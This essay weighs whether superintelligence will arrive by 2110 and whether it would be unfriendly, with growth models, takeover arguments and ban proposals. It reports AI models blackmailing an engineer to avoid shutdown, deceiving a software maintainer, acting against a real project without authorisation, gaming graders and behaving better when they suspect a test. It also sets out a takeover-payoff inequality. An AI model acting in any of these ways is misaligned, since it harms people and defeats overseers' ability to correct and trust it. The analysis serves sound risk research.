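A one-off speed-up would matter much less than one that keeps growing. Better AI can do more research, but each discovery also leaves fewer easy ones. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. A standard model of the growth rate g is

g = k R^λ A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. The constant k sets the scale. If AI does the research and effort rises in step with quality, then R = cA for some constant c, and

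g = k c^λ A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. If they are equal, software improves at a constant percentage rate, and if β is larger, growth slows. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows one example of accelerating growth and one of slowing growth, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
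|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in both cases. In the fast case, the formula gives infinite quality after 5.3 years, so something the formula leaves out would have to limit progress before then. In the slow case, improvement never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

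A shortage of chips can turn a fast loop into a slow one. In Greenblatt's model, labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the combined effect of labour and compute. If compute stays fixed, the λ of 0.8 therefore falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which makes the loop slow because it is below the β of 0.5. AI with better research taste would help because it would get more out of each experiment.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping Moore's law going required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent. For growth to stay steady, λ × 0.07 must equal β × 0.35, so λ was about five times β. Chips had become much harder to improve, but a loop in which better chips supplied proportionally more research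 would still have accelerated. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that β was about three times λ, so the same loop would have slowed. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but he argues that its gains show sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

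The loop could be that weak if research effort (R) rises more slowly than software quality (A). Software that is twice as efficient may let a company run twice as many AI researchers without getting twice as much useful research from them. If R grows as A^φ, the condition becomes φλ > β. With φ at 0.2, λ would have to be more than five times β.

Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he published in September. METR's November findings weaken that point but don't refute it, since a single increase in pace is not a runaway. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The trend should keep getting steeper during 2027 if the loop is strong, and stay roughly straight if nostalgebraist is right.

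In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied to sceptics of a different kind. One had argued that most of the work in AI research lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. This supports the idea that AI research suits automation, but it doesn't supply a value for λ or β, so it doesn't change Naam's estimate.

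### From AI research to everything else

Even a loop that works well might produce a system that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at other work. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to replace the best AI researchers, whereas a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also has to beat the best surgeons, negotiators and managers. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who expected progress to stall between SAR and TED-AI has no reason to change their mind because of it.

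The most likely obstacle is data. A laboratory can test a new training method in hours by measuring the loss, but it may need years, and access to a business, to learn whether a business strategy works. Thousands of AI researchers thinking at high speed can't make customers or patients respond faster.

Patel gives reason to think the obstacle is smaller than it looks. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered text more cleverly and generated more synthetic text. An automated AI researcher could do this work too, because it takes expertise in machine learning rather than in medicine or law.

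Patel also argues that advances in learning methods carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for text and images in general. They first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can't edit his videos, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. He expects AI systems that do AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models.

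This is a good argument that SAR would bring broad improvements, but a weaker one that it would lead to TED-AI within months. The study concerns pretraining, where the raw material was already on the internet, but nobody has written down most of what an experienced manager learns from seeing how decisions turn out. A SAR might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, as humans do, but that would be a new discovery rather than a continuation of the trend Patel measured.

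The obstacle looks much less serious over a century. If a SAR arrived as late as 2060, companies would still have fifty years to collect experience from outside the laboratory, and could do so in thousands of workplaces at once. Even if each lesson took five years to arrive, there would be time for ten rounds of learning. The step from SAR to TED-AI is a strong reason to doubt forecasts for 2027 or 2028, but only a modest reason to doubt forecasts for 2110.

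### What a weak loop does to a century

A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds things up as long as people keep adding chips and staff. Suppose these outside inputs make research effort grow at a steady rate n, on top of what better software contributes. In the long run, software then improves at the rate

g = λn / (β − λ),

compared with λn/β without the loop. The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth in software by

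1 / (1 − S),

where S = λ/β is its strength and 1 is the level at which it would sustain itself. If Naam's measure corresponds to S, his estimate puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, and software would improve 11 to 25 per cent faster. In the slow case in the table, S is 0.625 and software would improve about 2.7 times as fast.

The feedback loop created by AI systems that do AI research can determine whether progress meets the deadline. In a pessimistic scenario, effective compute would grow only 1.42-fold a year without the loop, with half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from better algorithms. Starting from Grok 4, it would reach Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 operations in about 2120, ten years too late. A loop with a strength of 0.2 would bring the date forward to about 2110, and one with a strength of 0.625 to about 2077, though neither comes close to an explosion.

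If AI systems greatly accelerate AI research, superintelligence could arrive within a few years, though humans might no longer be running the research by then. If the acceleration is small, human researchers' prospects stay roughly the same as without it. Introducing Naam's essay on his blog, Noah Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

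AI assistance should therefore raise the chance that a century is long enough, but not by much. In most of the 10 per cent of cases where human researchers fail, larger models and new ideas both fail to produce some essential skill, and automated researchers would help least there. If they succeeded in a third of those cases, the estimate would rise from 0.9 to about 0.93.

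## Whether a superintelligence built without the theory would be unfriendly

A superintelligence could arrive long before 2110 and do no harm. The separate claim about danger is that one built without a theory of friendliness would be unfriendly.

### How the argument gets from intelligence to conflict

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. MIRI illustrates single-mindedness with the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness. Making it a better player wouldn't change that. Skill at finding ways to reach a goal doesn't determine what the goal is, so a very intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal.

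Systems with very different goals can have some of the same reasons to act. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites Omohundro's observation that more resources help with nearly any goal, and people are already using many of those resources. A system also can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death. In MIRI's example, an AI trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in its way as an obstacle, like a wall.

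Having a reason to seize control doesn't mean that it's worth trying. Suppose an AI gives a successful takeover the value T, cooperation with people the value C and a failed takeover the value F. If it thinks an attempt would succeed with probability s, the attempt looks better than cooperating only when

s > (C − F) / (T − F).

If an AI values a successful takeover (T) at 100, cooperation (C) at 60 and a failed takeover (F) at 0, it needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success to prefer attempting a takeover. A weak AI will therefore cooperate even if its goals are bad, while a superintelligence with the same goals might not. But if cooperation gave the AI nearly everything it wanted, the threshold would be close to 100 per cent. An AI that ruled out takeovers on principle wouldn't make this comparison.

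Human values are also complex, so a powerful AI whose goals leave something out can do great damage even if everything in them is good. The same goals might do little harm in a weak AI. Suppose people divide 100 units of resources between two things they care about, and their wellbeing is √(xy), where x and y are the amounts that go to each. An even split gives a wellbeing of 50. A weak AI whose only goal is to increase x might move the split to 60 and 40, which still gives about 49. A powerful one would move it to 100 and 0, which gives 0.

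Training selects for behaviour that scores well. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 MIRI report, calls this an extremely imprecise way to specify goals, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that gives honest answers might have honesty, approval or a high score as its goal, and the difference may not show until it meets a situation unlike its training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

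Goertzel's 2010 reconstruction of the argument began with a random mind, but later versions rely on training instead. Ngo argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) that realistic training processes could plausibly give advanced AI misaligned goals. MIRI is much more confident in *The Problem*. It expects any superintelligence to be strongly goal-directed, because finishing a long project requires returning to the goal after every unexpected setback. It also expects training to instil the wrong goal, and thinks people may not survive the first serious failure and so may have no chance to learn from it. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively.

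### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent training on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth and an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. Christiano put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

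His explanation is simpler than MIRI's. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. As long as people can tell good work from bad, the best way to score well is usually to do good work. An AI that could deceive its graders or take control of the grading would have an easier way. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, similarly said of the method Christiano helped invent that getting answers people like doesn't ensure that the system is pursuing the goals people intended.

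Christiano's figures also imply something about the premise itself. Interviewed by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of takeover in that year at significantly more than 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of takeover given superintelligence is more than

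0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.30.

This is only a lower limit, for a superintelligence that people build in a great hurry. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50 per cent chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might do better. If three approaches each had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one worked. But they could easily fail together if they all depend on people's ability to recognise bad behaviour.

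### Whether intelligence brings empathy

Goertzel doubted that empathy and intelligence are independent. He thought enough real-world intelligence might give an AI a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other minds, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, one commenter argued that it would be stupid for an AI to destroy humanity for a quick gain, because it would lose the benefits of cooperating with people indefinitely.

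The economic law of comparative advantage seems to support this. It says that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything, because each can specialise. But others in the discussion replied that the law compares trading with people to ignoring them, and leaves out replacing them. Suppose an AI could gain one unit of value a year by trading with a person, or a hundred by using the land and energy that keep that person alive to run machines. The AI would gain more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it would gain the most by taking the land and energy. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped "trading" with once they had cars.

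People might survive even if a superintelligence had no use for them. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay posted on LessWrong by 2012, observes that evolution produced humans without any attempt at friendliness, yet humans spend some resources on protecting whales and endangered species. A superintelligence could leave people very well off by spending only a tiny share of its resources on them. This is a fair objection to the idea that anything short of perfect values means extinction. It is less reassuring about whether an AI would care even that much, because humans evolved as social animals who depended on one another, and they wiped out many species before they started protecting any.

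### What "not automatically nice" proves

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan replied to four statements from Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and that an AI needn't hate people to hurt them. But he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this premise plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that frightened him no more than un-nice governments already did.

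Caplan was right about the logic, because the orthogonality thesis shows only that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, not that it is likely, a distinction Goertzel also draws. One of Caplan's readers tried to estimate the probability by giving each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50 per cent chance and multiplying them, which gave about 6 per cent. But the fourth statement was the conclusion that the other three were meant to support, so the reader counted part of the argument twice.

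Yudkowsky asked Caplan which of three things he believed: that a single-minded AI smarter than people wouldn't be dangerous, that such an AI wouldn't become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident. Other readers disputed the third. One pointed out that every large program has bugs, and that programmers fix them by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which nobody can do for the world. Another thought Caplan had already conceded the point, because if many goals lead to harmful behaviour, people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident.

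Caplan's comparison with people holds only while nobody is too powerful. An ordinary selfish person has to deal with neighbours, employers and police, and needs other people's cooperation to get almost anything done. Caplan didn't expect any AI to gain such a lead over humans, and thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky on that point. The premise about unfriendliness assumes that lead, because it concerns what would happen if people did build a superintelligence. Caplan correctly observed that Yudkowsky still had to show that dangerous goals were likely, but he had little else to offer for that case.

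### AI systems are not random minds

Developers don't choose minds at random, which would almost certainly produce one that didn't care about people at all. They train models on vast amounts of human writing, reward them for helpful conduct and withdraw models that behave badly. Goertzel thought the best way to teach an AI human values was through interaction in real life. Present training relies on human writing and feedback, so it is closer to his approach than to writing out a formal goal.

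This weakens any argument that simply counts goals. Suppose a thousand different goals would all produce the behaviour that training rewards, and only one of them is the goal the developers intended. If training is k times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular alternative, the chance of getting it is

k / (k + 999).

This is 0.1 per cent if k is 1, 50 per cent if k is 999 and 90 per cent if k is about 9,000. Nobody knows k. It could be large, because people constantly write about honesty and kindness, or small, because "get a high score" is a simple goal that fits the training at least as well. Working out the probability requires an estimate of how likely training is to produce each alternative, as well as the number of alternatives.

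People also disagree about how close an AI's values must be to human ones. Goertzel thought human values were robust, but the 2012 draft warned of near misses, such as an AI that loves humanity, decides that life is a kind of disease and painlessly puts everyone to sleep. The draft suggested that an AI whose builders had tried and narrowly failed to make it friendly could be worse than one whose builders hadn't tried. A commenter replied that people weren't skilled enough for a near miss to be the main danger, and were far more likely to build an AI that simply killed them.

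The draft supported this concern with a geometric argument. Suppose an AI can be wrong about each of n values by up to one unit in either direction, and is safe if its total distance from the ideal is no more than one unit. The possible errors fill a cube, and the safe ones fill the sphere inside it. With two values, the safe region (a circle inside a square) takes up 79 per cent of the total. With ten values it takes up 0.25 per cent, and with twenty about one part in 40 million. These figures assume that a large error in each value is as likely as a small one. If training kept every error below 1/√n, which is about 0.22 for twenty values, the AI would always be safe. So the complexity of human values shows that training must be accurate, but not that enough accuracy is impossible.

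An AI may not need exact human values to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. An accountant, for example, can leave a client's money alone without sharing the client's tastes. This would make the developers' task easier, but they would still have to make sure that the AI follows instructions when it has a real opportunity to take control.

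### Training that carried over to new situations

Many people expect present methods to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Developers can reward decent behaviour just as they reward correct answers, so if models learn general skills from particular exercises, they may also learn general decency. The usual reply is that mistaken goals are harder to correct than mistaken beliefs. A false belief about bridges causes trouble whenever someone builds a bridge, but training corrects a bad goal only when it leads to behaviour that graders notice and mark down.

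The best evidence that decency can generalise comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier study, Anthropic had put models into fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main cause was a tendency from pretraining that later training had failed to suppress, rather than badly chosen rewards. That doesn't fit Christiano's explanation particularly well, since a model that picks up villainous behaviour from stories isn't trying to maximise a score.

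The researchers then compared kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases much like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. They had more success with examples in which the model advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight. These examples are quite unlike the test because the model has nothing at stake, yet training on them cut its own misconduct on the test to about zero. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 84 million tokens of test-like cases. Training on Anthropic's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

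This supports the optimists, because the argument from training gives reason to doubt that models would generalise in this way. But the test is unusual. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to make policymakers take the risk seriously. The 96 per cent rate therefore shows what a model would do under strong temptation, but is little evidence of how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A perfect score likewise shows that developers fixed one well-known failure. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

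The fixes that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found also carried over to new tests. But Anthropic's summary of that work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's December interpretability update that alignment training often generalises poorly.

### The UK institute's incident and replay

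In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual cyber safeguards. During the challenge, the model took harmful, unauthorised actions against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

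In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which tested whether the model attacked because it took the scenario for a simulation where nobody could get hurt. The researchers replayed the scenario with altered instructions. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate at which it attacked. Yet when they asked it about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

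The replay doesn't completely rule out the excuse, because the model may not have believed the researchers. It does show that a leading model can know an action is harmful and still take it. That matters for the hope that AI will absorb human values from human writing. Reading is a good way for an AI to learn what people value, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about it. Christiano used the same incident in his lectures as an example of an AI gaming its task when people were an obstacle. The model's behaviour looks much more like MIRI's ball on a hill than like hatred or a wish for power.

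Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also more often remarked that someone was testing them. Suppose a model attacks in half the runs it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it becomes suspicious in 80 per cent of runs instead of 20, its attack rate falls from 40 per cent to 10, even though its conduct in real situations hasn't changed. The institute's results don't establish how much of the newer models' improvement comes from such suspicion. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's broader warning that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants.

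### From present models to a superintelligence

Tests can reveal a good deal about behaviour in situations like the ones they cover. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about

3 / n.

After a thousand clean trials, the formula puts the rate below 0.3 per cent, but only if later situations resemble the trials. A superintelligence would also face what Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs, which are situations where going rogue could succeed. Developers can't safely run a thousand trials in which a superintelligence has a real chance to take over the world. In every trial where it has no such chance, it has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, according to the takeover inequality.

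Behavioural tests can't prove that a superintelligence is friendly, but they can provide evidence. MIRI's conclusion that they can't show whether it is friendly is therefore too strong. Engineers often rely on tests that differ from the conditions of use, which works when the differences don't affect the result. A car performs the same way whether or not the crash is a test, so crash tests are a good guide to later crashes. With AI, the worrying difference is that the system might behave well because it detects that people are watching, so evidence about whether present models do this, and whether training can stop them, is relevant to stronger systems too.

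Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. The UK incident shows that present methods can produce a capable model that disregards an innocent person's interests, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't remove that tendency. The incident doesn't show that the tendency will survive several more generations of training. Kutasov and colleagues show that developers can teach models some principles that they apply beyond the training examples, but not that those principles would hold in a system that can outwit its developers.

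### Three possible outcomes

A superintelligence could be friendly even if nobody had a theory of friendliness. Trial and error might give it good values, or a dependable habit of following instructions, much as parents often raise decent children without a theory of ethics. This would be partly luck, because nobody could have explained beforehand why the AI's good behaviour would last. An AI that followed instructions could also harm people if its owner ordered it to. Goertzel worried more about malicious people using early AI than about AI acting alone.

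A superintelligence might also have flawed goals that people can still correct. It might flatter its users, cut corners or neglect something important, but allow its developers to retrain it or shut it down. Other AI systems might help police it, as one of Caplan's readers suggested. Another reader answered that police who protect AIs from one another needn't protect people, just as human police don't protect squirrels.

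The claim of danger holds only if the superintelligence is both unfriendly and impossible to correct. If an AI becomes powerful before it has the right goals, MIRI expects it to resist any attempt to change its goals. To correct it, people would also have to notice the problem and agree on what to do. Christiano warned that an AI could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the problem was AI or a government abusing its power.

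The correctable outcome may not last, because developers will keep building new generations. Suppose that with each generation they have a chance f of getting the goals right for good and a chance e of losing the ability to correct them. If development continues indefinitely, the chance of ending up beyond correction is

e / (e + f).

If f is 10 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the result is one third. If competition halved the time for safety work and f fell to 5 per cent, the result would be one half. Yudkowsky's argument that small errors compound over many self-modifications implies that f is nearly zero, because he thinks no success without a theory would be permanent.

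Over a century, developers might have decades to improve their methods, which makes correction more likely. But the leading companies are in a hurry, AI systems increasingly help to design their successors, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a model that cares about people from one that behaves well only when it has to. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a superintelligence built without the theory would be unfriendly beyond correction is about 0.5. This estimate is much less certain than those for feasibility, and the evidence is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.9.

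## What could stop the program and what evidence would change the estimate

A war, a change of mind or an enforced ban could keep people from building a superintelligence by 2110 even if they had everything they needed to build one. The last premise of the feasibility claim is that nothing stops the work. Chalmers defines a "defeater" as anything that keeps humans or AI systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the statement that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be true whatever happened.

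Chalmers considered several possible "defeaters", or things that could stop the program, including disasters, shortages of resources and motivation. He thought the most likely were motivational, in that people might not want to build the machine or somebody might stop them, but he also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters at all. Shortages of chips, energy and money already count against the premise about inputs, so counting them here would lower the estimate twice for the same reason.

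### Disasters, disinclination and prevention

To defeat the century claim, a disaster has to do so much damage everywhere that nobody can carry on, and the damage has to last until 2110. If a nuclear war in 2030 wrecked the chip industry and rebuilding took forty years, there would still be forty years left. Chalmers couldn't rule out a war or an accident that ended technological progress altogether. But such a disaster would have to happen before somebody built a superintelligence. If it has a chance h of happening in any year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is

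(1 − h)^n.

With h at 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a disaster is about 8 per cent by 2110 but only 2.4 per cent by 2050. Anything that brings superintelligence closer therefore leaves less time for a disaster to prevent it.

Disinclination would stop the program only if almost everyone shared it and nobody changed their mind. Suppose ten groups could build a superintelligence, and each has a 90 per cent chance of declining to do so in any given decade. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten decline is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, for one decade and 0.9^80, or about one in 4,600, for eight decades. Real groups influence one another, so a frightening accident might deter them all at once. But falling costs would keep adding groups that could build one. Chalmers pointed out that AI systems might also decline to build their successors, but that a single AI with a strong goal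 of creating better ones could be enough, at least if no other advanced AI existed yet to restrain it.

A ban can work even if many people want to build the machine, as long as the enforcers can reach all of them. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but it only has to succeed until 2110 to make the century claim false. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2050, a ban has to delay it for sixty years. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 55 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2 per cent, the chance of lasting sixty years falls to 30 per cent, and if it is 5 per cent, to about 5 per cent.

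The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and is still in force, so a ban on a dangerous technology can last for decades. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then, and a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone broke it even once.

### What an enforceable ban would require

MIRI once hoped to solve the friendliness problem before anyone built a superintelligence, and some of its staff now work on ways to stop people from building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Grok 4's training run used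 about 500 times the upper limit.

The coalition would enforce these limits by locating existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory and inspecting what their owners used them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. If a country refused to join, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its projects.

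The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, which its drafters regard as normally a bad idea but necessary here. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would match Grok 4's effective compute in less than six years. It would reach Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 operations, after

log(10^17) / log 3 ≈ 36 years,

or in about 2062. A cap on chips alone might therefore only postpone superintelligence within the century, although scarce computing power would also slow the research. Scher and colleagues think research limits are enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services.

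The treaty has to cover the whole world to be of much use. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They expect the treaty's weak points to be countries that stay outside it and secret projects run by members. A government that suspected a secret project might abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence itself.

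They judged in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but would become less effective as AI improved. One reason was that the treaty mainly controls training. They warned that once existing models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use those models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this stage is close.

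The treaty could also make the century claim false by achieving its purpose. Its drafters want the ban to last until alignment research has succeeded for several years and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence. If researchers used that time to complete a friendliness theory, people might still build a superintelligence before 2110, but they would have the theory when they did.

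### The American accord and bills

No such ban is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for one didn't exist. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general, since Trump ordered the government that day to use "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text fits on one page and asks the companies for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Neither article mentions a limit on model size or capability.

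Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill that would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer in July, so that clause might cover models that already exist. The department would have to seek international agreements, because without them the law would stop only American developers.

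The bill was unlikely to pass Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither the Sanders proposal nor two milder ones had a timetable for a vote. By December there were three more detailed bills, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none would ban superintelligence. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

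Fear of losing a race is the main obstacle to stronger limits. When Chalmers discussed preventing superintelligence with cadets and staff at West Point before 2010, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The argument would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits and allowed inspections.

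A serious worldwide ban has perhaps a one in four chance of starting early enough to matter and, if it does, about a one in three chance of lasting long enough. The chance that a ban defeats the claim is therefore 8 or 9 per cent. Disasters add about 4 per cent, and a pause in which researchers develop the theory of friendliness adds a little more. That leaves a probability of about 0.85 that nothing stops the work.

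### A forecast that moved in November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast dates and the reasons for them, so its forecasts show how evidence can change an estimate. In December 2025 it introduced a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. One reason for the change was that the length of coding task AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered the task length required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new Claude model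 had impressed him so much.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their forecast dates in August and were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029.

In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a figure that high by then at less than 4 per cent. Within days the whole team thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027.

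They reached the new dates partly by extending recent trends. A straight line through recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and a curve fitted to staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028. They also ran many simulations of their model with different assumptions and kept only those in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. The median date for a SAR in those simulations was February 2027. It became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the remaining simulations then usually had slower growth.

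Filtering is a sound method, but here it relies on simulations that the team had considered very unlikely. The team tried to find out why the model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. A surprising measurement is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose someone gave a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure half the time if it was true and 5 per cent of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that it is true is

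0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

If METR would make that mistake only 1 per cent of the time, the answer is 0.68. How far the estimate should move therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's methods, and METR itself allowed for a wide range.

The new dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they don't predict whether anything will stop the work. In the same post, the team called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would not necessarily be wrong.

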